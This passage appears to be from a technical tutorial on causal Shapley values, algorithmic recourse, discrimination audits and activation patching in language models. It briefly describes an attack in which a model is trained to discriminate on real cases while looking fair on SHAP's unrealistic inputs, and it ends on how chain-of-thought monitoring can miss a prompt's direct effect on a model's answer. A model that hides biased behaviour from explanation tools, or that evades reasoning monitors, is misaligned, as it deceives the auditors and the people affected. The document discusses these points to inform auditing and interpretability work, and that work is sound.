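When a feature's causal value differs from its marginal value, we should be able to name the arrows that cause the difference. In the bicycle study, the season gains credit through its arrow to temperature, and in the robot study, the joint angles gain credit through their arrows to the distances.

The lever's angle at the moment of grasping fails this test. It loses credit because the graph puts the joints before the lever. That order is right while the arm is pushing or pulling, but moving a joint can't move the lever until the gripper touches it. Before then, the lever's angle affects the joints, because the network reads the angle and moves the joints to reach the lever. The low value therefore probably comes from using the wrong graph for this moment. A better analysis would use one graph before contact and another after it, or treat each feature at each time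 step as a separate variable.

If several graphs are plausible, the analyst can repeat the calculation with each. In *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, Bucur mentions a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States that used three plausible causal orders. A conclusion is reliable in this respect if it holds under every graph that experts consider possible. If a feature's sign or rank depends on an arrow that nobody can confirm, the report should give the range of results and name the arrow. Agreement among the graphs does not prove a conclusion, because they may all leave out the same common cause.

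Where possible, the best check is to change a feature in the world and recalculate the prediction. An engineer could move one of the robot's joints by a few degrees, take all eight sensor measurements again and enter them into the network. The change in its output would be the joint's total effect at that moment. Entering the new joint angle with the seven other original measurements would give the direct effect. If the measured distances differ from those the causal model predicted, the graph or the estimated distributions are wrong.

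The analyst should compare the result of such an experiment with the total effect, not the Shapley value. In the simple bicycle model, a season of −1 has a total effect of −80 and a Shapley value of −40, so an experiment that found −80 would confirm the causal model.

### Impossible inputs

Computing marginal values can require predictions for impossible cases, like the licensed driver under 16 mentioned earlier. Jullum and colleagues consider this one reason these values can mislead when features are strongly correlated. In the Washington data, for example, marginal sampling can combine a temperature of 30 °C with a perceived temperature of 0 °C. In the robot study, it can combine the joint angles of one position with the distances of another, which is impossible if the lever's base stays in place.

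A developer can also use this to deceive people. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which the developer trains a model to discriminate on real cases but behave harmlessly on the unrealistic ones that SHAP generates, so the explanation makes the model look fair.

Defenders of marginal values reply that a strange response to a strange input is part of the formula's behaviour. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives some support for this view. In simulated data with correlated features, marginal sampling was better than conditional sampling at finding the pair of features that worked together in the model. Avoiding unrealistic inputs also requires modelling how the features vary together, and this second model can be wrong.

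The reply is convincing for a programmer who wants to know what the formula would do if a sensor failed, but less so for explaining the prediction for an ordinary day, because part of the credit then depends on predictions for days that could never happen.

Causal values only partly avoid the problem. For v(temperature), the season is still drawn from the whole year, so a hot July day can become a hot January day. Adding causes before their effects avoids this, as do conditional values, provided the estimated distributions are accurate.

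An analyst can check how unrealistic the generated cases are by comparing them with the nearest real ones. If many are far from any real case, and small changes to the model's training change the explanation, its values aren't reliable. Combining closely related features can help. If temperature and perceived temperature form one group, the software always samples them together, and few readers will need separate explanation values for them.

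### Do causal explanations help people?

Heskes and colleagues left this question to future user studies. Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition, but they base this on their own reading of three moments and did not test it on other people. They expect their plots to be useful mainly to experts and suggest that other users may prefer to hear what would have happened if something had been different.

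According to Sarpong and Commey, few evaluations of feature attribution involve real experts and real tasks, although those that do often give the results most relevant to decisions. Most evaluations use only the model, so they can't predict what people will find convincing. On a set of language tasks, even methods with good scores often failed to pick out the words that people had marked as evidence.

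A useful study would measure understanding separately from preference. For example, it could show people either the marginal or the causal values for the two days at 13 °C and then ask how the prediction would change if the temperature or the season were different. People might prefer the causal explanation and still answer wrongly, especially if they mistook the season's share for its total effect.

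### What a report should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for any study that uses feature attribution:

- the model and the output explained;
- the features, including any groups;
- the baseline;
- the value function;
- the method for choosing sets of features;
- the mathematical properties that the method has;
- the number of samples and the uncertainty;
- a sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when random numbers replace the model's weights;
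- a measure of how faithful or stable the explanation is;
- known problems that may apply.

They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. Their example is a credit model with two correlated features, income and the debt-to-income ratio. They mention the correlation as a known problem, but a reader who wants total effects also needs to know that a higher income lowers the ratio.

A report should give the formula for its value function, because the name alone is unreliable. For example, *Beyond Binary Cutoffs* calls a marginal calculation "do-calculus" SHAP. A report that uses shapr should also give the three causal settings, which determine the version of SHAP the program calculates.

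A report should also state what the SHAP values don't measure. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* (2026), on births after fertility treatment, warns that a high SHAP value for embryo quality or a woman's age doesn't mean that changing that feature would change the chance of a live birth. This warning is correct, but the paper's statement that SHAP values measure association and not causal effects is too broad. Marginal SHAP values do measure the causal effects of the inputs on the model's prediction.

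For the causal values in the bicycle study, a short disclosure could look like this:

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Question | Which changes in the world would change the predicted number of rentals? |
| Model | XGBoost, 100 rounds, trained on 80% of the days in 2011 and 2012 |
| Value function | v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) given do(X_S = x_S)] |
| Causal order | Trend, then season, then weather |
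| Correlations within groups | Hidden common cause for the season numbers; mutual influence for the weather |
| Division of credit | All orders equally |
| Estimation | Joint normal distribution, which misses the curved relationship between trend and season |
| Alternative graph to test | Trend and season in one group, with the calendar date as a hidden common cause |
| Not measured | Effects on the number of bicycles that people actually rent |

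## Using the explanation to advise people and to audit for discrimination

People who want to change a model's prediction about them need to know total effects, because changing one feature may change others. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know direct and indirect effects separately, because a person's ethnicity can affect a model's predictions even when ethnicity isn't an input.

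### Advice to a rejected applicant

Algorithmic recourse is advice on how to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use the example of a bank that grants a loan if:

salary + 5 × savings ≥ 225,000

The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in savings. This gives 75,000 + 125,000 = 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. If her savings stay the same, her salary has to rise to $100,000. A counterfactual explanation, which is a small change in the inputs that would reverse the decision, might be this raise or an increase in her savings to $30,000.

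But people in this example save 30% of their salary:

savings = 0.3 × salary + U

Each extra dollar of salary therefore adds 1 to the total directly and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 through savings, or 2.5 altogether. She needs a raise of only 25,000 / 2.5 = $10,000. With a salary of $85,000, her savings rise to $28,000, and the total is 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000. By the paper's measure of effort, which divides each change by the feature's range, this raise takes about half as much effort as saving an extra $5,000.

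An adviser who mistakes the direct effect for the total effect recommends a raise two and a half times as large as necessary, though that raise would still work. When direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, the advice can fail. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team whose model predicts a better rice harvest at a higher altitude, other things being equal. Temperature falls by about 1 °C for every 100 metres of altitude, so moving the paddy uphill may not improve the prediction at all.

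They also tested their method on German credit data, using linear equations fitted to it. For a 32-year-old man whom the model classified as risky, a search that ignored causal relationships recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for 800 less credit, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. For 50 rejected people, the non-causal advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. These percentages depend on how the researchers weighed a year of waiting against a smaller loan, and applicants may weigh them differently.

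### Counterfactuals for one person

The $85,000 figure applies to this applicant, not to everyone with her salary. As in a total dependence plot, we infer her disturbance U, then intervene on her salary and recompute her savings. Her savings are 25,000 and the equation predicts 0.3 × 75,000 = 22,500, so U = 2,500. With a salary of 85,000 and the same U, her savings become 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

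For an average person, U is 0. With a salary of $85,000, that person would have savings of $25,500 and a total of 212,500, and would need a salary of $90,000 to get the loan. Our applicant needs a lower salary because she saves more than is usual for people who earn what she does, and we assume she will keep doing so.

The result also depends on the kind of action she takes. Suppose her family gives her $2,000. If we write this as do(savings = 27,000), we delete the equation for savings, so a raise no longer increases them and she needs a salary of $90,000. But the gift wouldn't stop her from saving part of a raise. If we instead keep the equation and add the $2,000 to it, she needs only $81,000. Karimi and colleagues call this second form an additive intervention and recommend choosing between the two forms before calculating anything.

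They also distinguish between features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, features that change only in response to other features, such as a credit score, and features that can't change, such as race. Advice should never include raising a credit score, but it should account for the score rising when a person saves more.

### When the causal model is uncertain

The bank may not know how savings respond to a raise. Salary and savings could even vary together only because family wealth affects both.

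| Effect of a $1,000 raise on savings | Salary the applicant needs |
|---|---|
| +$300 | $85,000 |
| +$100 | $91,667 |
| None, because family wealth explains the correlation | $100,000 |

A cautious adviser could recommend $100,000, which is enough in all three cases, but some applicants would then give up on a loan they could have gotten.

More data can narrow the range of possible answers for one person but can't always settle which is right, because causal models that predict the same results for every observation and experiment can still imply different counterfactuals. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, unless the features that the person changes affect no others.

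Two proposed methods aim to give advice that will probably work. The first calculates the effect of an action for the individual, averaging over many possible equations, and recommends the action only if the expected prediction exceeds the threshold by a safety margin. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations and estimates the action's average effect on similar people, those who share the features that the action doesn't affect. The first method is more suitable if U describes the person, and the second if U describes circumstances that may change before the next application.

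In a simulated loan test with seven features and a logistic regression as the bank's model, advice from a single fitted linear causal model worked for only 19% of people. Averaging over equations worked for everyone and took about 17% more effort. The method based on similar people worked for 93% or 94%, with 41% to 54% more effort. The linear model probably did so badly because the action that takes the least effort puts a person exactly on the threshold, where any overestimate of its effect leads to another rejection. The result also depends on the bank's model. With a random forest, the same linear approach worked for 94%. All the methods assume that the causal graph is correct and has no hidden common causes.

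### Acceptance without improvement

Even correct advice about the prediction may leave the outcome unchanged. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict whether visitors have Covid. Cough drops can get an infected visitor through the door, but they don't cure the infection. The method of Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera could recommend them, because cough drops do have a total effect on the prediction. König and colleagues instead look for the cheapest action a that makes a good outcome likely enough:

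P(good outcome after the action | do(a), the person's features) ≥ target

They argue that a hospital or bank that promises to honour other kinds of advice commits itself to wrong predictions. If it doesn't make that promise, people may follow the advice and find that the model has changed.

Advice can cause such a change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) describes a company that invites programmers to interviews if they have a master's degree or are active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active on GitHub, many will use tools that post automatically. When the company next retrains its model, the model will give less weight to GitHub activity, and the company will reject these applicants again.

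In a test on college admissions, König and colleagues retrained the model on data that included people who had followed the advice. The acceptance rate among these people fell by nearly 80% when the advice came from counterfactual explanations or ordinary causal recourse, but did not change when it came from improvement-focused recourse. The researchers had made it easier to act on effects of the outcome than on its causes, so the drop may be smaller in other settings.

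Acting on a real cause is not always safe either. In another of their examples, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified, so the company accepts everyone with a degree. The rejected applicants have no degree and are all unqualified. If they get degrees, only 18% of them become qualified, but the model can't distinguish them from the other graduates. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, only about 43% of applicants with a degree are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

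Research in 2026 has moved on to designing the model and the advice together. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) simulates applicants who take the actions that raise their scores most for the effort. The bank then retrains its model on the results, and the cycle repeats. In one test, applicants could not change their savings directly, but their savings still changed substantially because they changed other features that affect savings. On credit data from Taiwan, the model eventually stopped changing at every strength of response tested, but on simulated loan data it did not when people responded strongly. The method requires a known causal model, and the paper leaves uncertainty about the causal graph to future work.

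### Understanding a decision and contesting it

A counterfactual explanation can be bad advice and still correctly explain why the bank's formula rejected someone. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) argues that understanding a decision requires true beliefs about which inputs caused it. Baron uses the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause: an input is a direct cause if some possible change to it would change the decision while the other inputs stay fixed. Salary and savings are both direct causes in the loan example. The formula would have approved the applicant with a salary of $100,000 and the same savings, although the applicant doesn't need to earn that much.

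According to Baron, a counterfactual explanation always identifies at least one real cause, since it describes a change to the inputs that reverses the decision. If the change involves several inputs, Baron treats them as a single variable and calls each of them part of a cause. This is slightly too broad, because if a higher salary together with a different shoe size would reverse the decision, shoe size counts as part of a cause even if the formula ignores it. We can fix this by requiring that every input in the group be necessary for the reversal.

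Counterfactual explanations can leave out causes of a decision, because they report only the smallest changes that would alter it. Baron imagines a loan applicant called Alex whose bank counts a change of race as larger than any other change. Race then never appears in the explanation, even if changing it alone would have got him the loan. Baron therefore proposes giving people a list of all the causes, to help them contest the decision, and a list of feasible changes, to help them act. It is unclear whether anyone can compute the complete list of causes for a large model, because it has to cover combinations of inputs.

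The list of changes the applicant could make would be more useful to them if it were based on total effects. The list of causes would show Alex whether the formula responds to race, but only if race is one of the formula's inputs.

### A model that never receives ethnicity

Suppose a bank scores applicants from a majority group A and a minority group B with this formula:

score = 3 × income + 40 × postcode + 1.5 × age − 10 × ethnicity

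Income is in thousands of dollars. Postcode is 1 for areas where few borrowers have defaulted and 0 elsewhere, and ethnicity is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. On average, members of B earn $5,000 less than members of A and are ten years younger. 40% of B live in areas with few defaults, compared with 90% of A. We assume that membership of B causes the differences in income and postcode, for example through discrimination by employers and landlords. It doesn't cause the difference in age, which comes from the history of migration to the country. Within each group, income, postcode and age are independent.

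B's average score is 60 points lower, with 15 points due to income, 20 to postcode, 15 to age and 10 to the ethnicity term.

If the bank deletes the ethnicity term, the direct effect disappears. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) proves in general that a protected attribute has no direct effect on any individual if no arrow runs from it to the output. But a gap of 50 points remains. Retraining the model without ethnicity could even restore part of the 10 points that the deletion removed, because the new formula may give more weight to postcode, which carries some of the same information. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives such proxies as the reason removing the protected attribute doesn't ensure equal treatment.

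### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

In 2018 the computer scientists Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim showed how to divide a gap like this into three parts. Write Y(g, h) for the score of a person whose ethnicity input is g and whose income and postcode are those that the person would have had as a member of group h. The averages below are over the actual members of B, except for the last term of the first line:

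spurious part = E[Y(A, A) | B] − E[Y | A]

indirect part = E[Y(A, B) | B] − E[Y(A, A) | B]

direct part = E[Y(B, B) | B] − E[Y(A, B) | B]

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to E[Y | B] − E[Y | A], even in nonlinear models. Zhang and Bareinboim define the direct part using the reverse change, from B to A, and subtract it, which gives the same result. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes that last term as the advantage the group would have gained without direct discrimination.

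| Part | Original formula | Without the ethnicity term |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (age) | −15 | −15 |
| Indirect (income and postcode) | −35 | −35 |
| Direct | −10 | 0 |
| Total gap | −60 | −50 |

The spurious part is not an effect of ethnicity, because it would remain even if every member of B had been a member of A, with the income and postcode they would then have had.

The parts can also have opposite signs. In a hiring example in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), women have a direct disadvantage of 1/6 in their probability of getting the job, no indirect effect and a spurious advantage of 1/6. An auditor who compared only the hiring rates of men and women could easily miss the direct discrimination.

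### Effects along single paths

The indirect part combines the effects through income and postcode, which many people would judge differently. Path-specific fairness, which Silvia Chiappa developed in 2019, measures the effect along each path and requires only the effects along unacceptable paths to be zero. *PWSHAP* (Ter-Minassian, Clivio and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the idea with university admissions. Women may have a lower chance of admission because they apply more often to competitive departments, which many people consider acceptable, but also because an admissions officer is prejudiced against them. A single number for the effect of sex would combine both effects.

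PWSHAP, short for path-wise Shapley effects, calculates effects along paths from the conditional value function. For a feature T with two values, such as ethnicity, and a set S of other features with known values, it uses:

Ψ(S) = v(S and T = 1) − v(S and T = 0)

A mediator that is not in S can differ between the two terms, so Ψ(S) includes the path through it. If the mediator is in S, its value is fixed and the path is blocked. For the original scoring formula:

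| Known features S | Ψ(S) | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Income, postcode, age | −10 | Direct effect |
| Income, age | −30 | Direct effect and postcode path |
| Postcode, age | −25 | Direct effect and income path |
| Age | −45 | All effects of ethnicity |
| None | −60 | All effects and the spurious part |

The effect through postcode is therefore −30 − (−10) = −20, and the effect through income is −25 − (−10) = −15. The ordinary conditional Shapley value of ethnicity is a weighted sum of such terms, some of which contain the spurious part, so it can't separate the paths.

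Ter-Minassian and colleagues chose the conditional value function partly because it resists attacks in which a developer makes a model behave well only on unrealistic cases. The disadvantage is that the calculation doesn't use the directions of the arrows, which affect only how we interpret the result. If ethnicity did cause the age difference, the last two rows would contain the same numbers, but the 15 points between them would be an indirect effect. The paths also separate so neatly only because our features are independent within each group. In real data, knowing someone's income would tell us something about their postcode.

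### Which paths are acceptable

People who agree on every number in this example can still disagree about how much the bank discriminates. For the formula without ethnicity:

| What counts as discrimination | Size |
|---|---|
| Only the direct effect | 0 |
| The direct effect and the postcode path | −20 |
| Every effect of ethnicity | −35 |
| Any difference in average scores | −50 |

One argument for counting only the direct effect is that a bank is responsible for its own decisions, not for the housing market. The usual reply is that a bank that uses postcodes passes on the disadvantage that landlords created. It is harder to object to a bank using income, because income affects whether people can repay a loan, but employers may also have discriminated. Similar questions arise in university admissions. Applicants choose their department, but their schools may have discouraged some of them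 from certain subjects, and the university decides how many places each department has.

Counterfactual fairness is stricter, requiring that a person would get the same decision in a world where they belonged to another group (*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, 2020). This rules out all 35 points but still permits the 15 points for age. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) notes that causal definitions in general allow differences that the protected attribute does not cause. A young member of B may not be convinced that this is fair, particularly if age has little to do with repaying loans.

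The same paper treats the choice of acceptable paths as a value judgement, which causal language can make more explicit. The graph doesn't determine which paths are acceptable, and adding detail to it can make the choice harder. If living in a favoured postcode also helps people find better-paid jobs, there is a path from ethnicity through postcode and income to the score. Someone who accepts income but rejects postcode must decide whether to accept this path. The analysis also doesn't show whether living in a favoured postcode accurately predicts repayment.

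### Can anyone intervene on ethnicity?

A common objection is that ethnicity and sex have no defined effects because nobody can set them. In 2018, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a deeper version of this objection. She argued that race is a social category that consists partly of the differences in status and treatment that a causal graph shows as its effects, so it makes no sense to imagine changing someone's race while everything else about them stays the same.

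The objection is weak when applied to direct effects on a prediction, because an auditor can change the ethnicity input and run the model again. To test human decisions, researchers can send employers identical applications under names that suggest different ethnicities. This changes only the ethnicity the employer perceives, which is enough to detect direct discrimination.

Indirect effects are harder to defend. Pearl's reply about cholesterol, that do(X = x) describes an ideal intervention even if nobody can carry it out, is less convincing here because there are many possible ways to intervene on group membership. A member of B could have been born to different parents, or could have the same parents but be perceived by everyone as a member of A. Those two people would probably have different incomes, so the −35 has no definite meaning until the auditor specifies the comparison.

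An auditor can avoid part of the problem by intervening on mediators such as postcode rather than on ethnicity. If members of B lived in the favoured postcodes as often as members of A, the gap would shrink from 50 points to 30, which gives the same 20 points for postcode. This doesn't explain why members of B live elsewhere, so anyone who calls the 20 points discrimination needs separate evidence about the housing market.

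### Audits with incomplete information

An auditor may not know all the common causes. Suppose members of B are concentrated in a region where wages are low for everyone, and no one has recorded the region. Some of the 15 points for income are then spurious. If region could explain anything from none to all of them, the total effect of ethnicity lies between −35 and −20. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives upper and lower bounds of this kind for the direct, indirect and spurious parts. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that effects for small groups or individuals are less likely to be computable from observational data alone. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also develops such bounds, and divides the effect of race on a score for the risk of reoffending into the same three parts.

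Other recent audits need no causal graph. Ferrara's thesis includes a test that trains a second model to predict people's group from the Shapley values of the first model's predictions. If the second model does better than chance, the first treats the groups differently. The test can detect discrimination that averages hide, such as when a bonus for one feature offsets a penalty for another. But our bank would also fail the test because the Shapley values for age differ between A and B, so the test is stricter than most causal definitions of fairness.

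Another test in the thesis checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership among people with the same task-relevant features. For the bank's formula without ethnicity, an auditor who considers income, postcode and age task-relevant will find no dependence, while one who leaves out postcode will find a gap of 20 points.

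## Direct and total effects inside neural networks and language models

Season's indirect effect on the bicycle model's prediction depends on how season affects temperature, which isn't in the model's formula. Inside a neural network, by contrast, every step between the input and the output is part of the formula. A researcher can change the output of one part, rerun the later parts and record the new result. The distinction between direct and total effects therefore applies to a network's parts without any assumptions about the outside world.

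*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) treats a language model's sequence of calculations as its causal graph. An arrow runs from part A to part B if B's calculation uses A's output. The prompt replaces the disturbances U₁ and U₂, but researchers can see and choose it. They don't have to estimate any functions or rule out hidden common causes, because the program contains the complete causal model.

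### Layers and the running sum

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. The first, attention, uses several heads in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. The second, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes each token's list separately.

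Each part takes the current list as its input and adds its output to it. The list is therefore a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream:

sum after a layer = sum before it + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability. This conversion is linear except for one rescaling step, which McGrath and colleagues hold constant, so each part's output adds a definite amount to each token's score.

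There are two ways to measure how much a part matters. Both start by replacing its output with something else, which researchers call ablation:

- Direct effect: every other part's output stays as it was, so the score changes only by the part's own contribution.
- Total effect: all later parts run again on the changed sum, and their outputs may change too.

### A later part that compensates

Suppose a model completes a sentence about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and the right answer is "baseball". An attention layer A adds 4 to the score of "baseball". A later attention layer B adds more when A adds less, and a late MLP called C takes back part of what A added. The remaining parts add 2:

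B = 1 + 0.4 × (4 − A)

C = −0.3 × A

score = 2 + A + B + C

| Part | Intact model | A set to 0, later parts held | A set to 0, later parts respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining parts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| C | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Score | 5.8 | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The direct effect of removing A is −4, but the total effect is −1.2, because B and C offset 2.8 of the loss.

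Removing A lowers the score by 1.2 and removing B lowers it by 1, so A looks only slightly more important by this measure. Removing both lowers the score by 3.8, much more than 2.2, the sum of their total effects. Testing one part at a time therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on having at least one of them.

### Compensation in real models

McGrath and colleagues found this pattern in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, and measured the direct and total effects on the score of the model's most likely answer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a part can also disrupt later parts that use its output.

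In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also helped the score recover by lowering it less when the output of an attention layer that had raised it was replaced. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, the same share as in the example above.

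Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, since later layers build on their output. The last layers have mostly direct effects because few parts come after them. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the compensating response.

It is unclear why a network would learn to compensate for missing layers, since nobody removes them in ordinary use. This model learned to do so without dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and that had earlier been proposed as the explanation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break parts of a network, which would favour networks with backups.

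More recent work has found a related process in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running sum in seven families of open models. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and sometimes fell to −0.4, which means each layer undid part of what the previous one had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

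A negative similarity could have a common cause, such as the prompt. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues varied the earlier layer's contribution from zero to twice its normal size before the next layer received it. The correction grew almost in proportion to the contribution, so the next layer responds to the earlier one. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer often added something in the same direction as the missing output, which looks like the Hydra effect.

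The next layer's correction cancels some directions of the earlier output almost completely and strengthens others by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a layer adds several possible interpretations and the next one removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at "202" in the number 1,808,202, a layer might add "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". If a later layer cancels much of an output, the output's direct effect overstates how much of it survives.

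Total effects can mislead in the other direction. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) removes four, six or all eight attention heads from one layer of a small research model, and accuracy stays close to normal on average. Every other layer keeps its heads, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without attention.

### From a word in the prompt to the answer

Researchers can also change a word in the prompt and measure how much of the change's effect passes through a given part of the network. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues did this for gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the small version gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this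 ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

The indirect effect through one part of the model is the change in the model's output when the prompt keeps "nurse" but the part is given the value it would have had with "man". The direct effect is the change when the prompt has "man" but the part is held at its "nurse" value. These are Pearl's natural effects, with the part as the mediator.

"Direct" has a different meaning here than in the work on compensation:

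| Study | What the researchers change | What "direct" covers |
|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | The output of one part | That part's own contribution to the score |
| Vig and colleagues | A word in the prompt | Everything that does not pass through the chosen part |

An attention head's own contribution to the score therefore counts as a direct effect in the first row and as part of the indirect effect in the second.

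Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to get 2,873 examples. The average total effect in small GPT-2 was 112, compared with 0.12 in the same network with random weights, so the gender bias came from training. To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". A search found 10 of the 144 heads that were enough to match the indirect effect of all of them, and the first six it selected were in layers 4 and 5. The direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, which isn't guaranteed in nonlinear models.

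In small GPT-2, the indirect effects of individual neurons (the single numbers in each list) added up to only 4.0, but changing all neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify each other. Part of this gap probably comes from the scale. If two neurons each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1, but together they quadruple it, for an effect of 3. Vig and colleagues report that their findings also hold for other measures of bias, so the scale may not explain the whole gap.

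Current work uses the same kind of replacement, now usually called activation patching. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) applies it to the open models Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B when they choose which external tool to use. It replaces the output of one part of the model with that part's output from a run with a different user request. The tokens of the request matter most in early layers, and the largest later effects come from attention at the last token of the prompt. The five strongest attention heads account for about 22% of the summed effects of all heads in Gemma and 6% in Qwen. Qwen's share is lower partly because it has four times as many heads.

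One part can also affect the output by changing another part, and *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this effect in two runs. In the baseball example, the first run sets A to 0, and B rises to 2.6. The second run keeps A at 4 but sets B to 2.6, which raises the score from 5.8 to 7.4. Removing A therefore has an effect of +1.6 through B. The same procedure gives +1.2 through C. Adding these to the direct effect of −4 gives the total effect of −1.2.

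This version lets all the parts between A and B respond, so a large effect doesn't show that A sends information directly to B. An older version holds the other parts fixed to find direct connections.

### The replacement value

All these numbers depend on what the researcher replaces the original output with. In the baseball example, suppose A usually adds 1 to the score of "baseball" on other prompts, but subtracts 2 when the prompt is about a hockey player.

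| Replacement for A | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −4 | −1.2 |
| Its average on other prompts (1) | −3 | −0.9 |
| Its value on a prompt about a hockey player (−2) | −6 | −1.8 |

The choice of replacement matters even more for a part that adds the same amount on every prompt. If A always added 4, replacing its output with zero would still have a direct effect of −4, but replacing it with A's output from another prompt would have no effect. Zero is suitable for testing whether the model depends on the part's output, but a value from another prompt is better for testing whether it depends on what the part computed from this particular prompt.

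Replacing a part's output with zeros may also put the network in a state that no prompt produces, which is the same problem as impossible inputs in a table of features. McGrath and colleagues instead replaced the output with outputs copied from 15 other prompts. This removed the part's direct contribution on average, but the results varied widely between single replacements, so a study that uses only one per prompt can be unreliable.

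A copied value can still conflict with the rest of the running sum, for example if a fact about hockey enters a calculation about Wagner. Matched prompts, such as those with "nurse" and "man", reduce this risk because almost everything else stays the same. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), patching works only if the network stores information in an orderly enough way that a new value changes the answer without ruining the model's performance. The paper's experiment used values built from information about which word was the subject, verb or object of a sentence, instead of copied values. The results were nearly identical to those of ordinary patching, which supports this view, at least for simple sentences.

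The size of a replacement can also change how much later parts compensate. In the baseball example, the equations are linear, so 70% of the direct effect disappears whatever the size of the replacement. But Patrawala and colleagues found that later parts compensate less once the earlier layer's output is more than twice its normal size. This may explain why people who try to steer a model by amplifying one of its internal features often have to use extreme values, up to ten times the normal maximum.

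### A known graph with unlabelled parts

As with tabular features, the parts of a network can rank differently by direct effect than by total effect, the effects need not add up, and each is relative to a reference value. But anyone with the model's weights can compute both effects exactly, so the hardest steps for the bicycle company, finding the arrows and estimating how one feature responds to another, are unnecessary.

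It is hard to decide which parts of a network to measure the effects of. A number in the running sum has no agreed meaning, unlike temperature or season, whose meanings are settled before anyone builds a model. Researchers also disagree about whether to study single numbers, heads, layers or combinations of numbers. McGrath and colleagues chose whole layers, while acknowledging that these are probably too coarse. The choice affects the results, because a connection between two heads in different layers is an indirect effect if we study heads, but part of a single unit if we treat those layers as one block.

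The labels people later give to heads and features are hypotheses about what they do. One head that Vig and colleagues found, in layer 5, connects "she" to the nurse and "he" to the farmer. This head plausibly finds the person a pronoun refers to, but the intervention shows only that changing the head changes the bias, and the head may do other things in other sentences. Automatic labels have the same weakness. Patrawala and colleagues cite a study in which a language model judged over half of the active features in a network to be irrelevant or only vaguely related to the text. They suggest that some of these features were contributions that the next layer would cancel.

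### Written reasoning as a mediator

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is a mediator that is easy to read. The prompt can affect the answer through the text or directly, because the model still has access to the prompt when it answers. People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought may miss the prompt's direct effect.

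Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure both paths. They add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor prefers a certain answer. They then combine each version of the prompt with each version of the reasoning. Suppose the results for one question are:

| Prompt | Reasoning written | Probability of the hinted answer |
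|---|---|---|
| No hint | Without the hint | 0.10 |
| Hint | Without the hint | 0.30 |
| No hint | With the hint | 0.50 |
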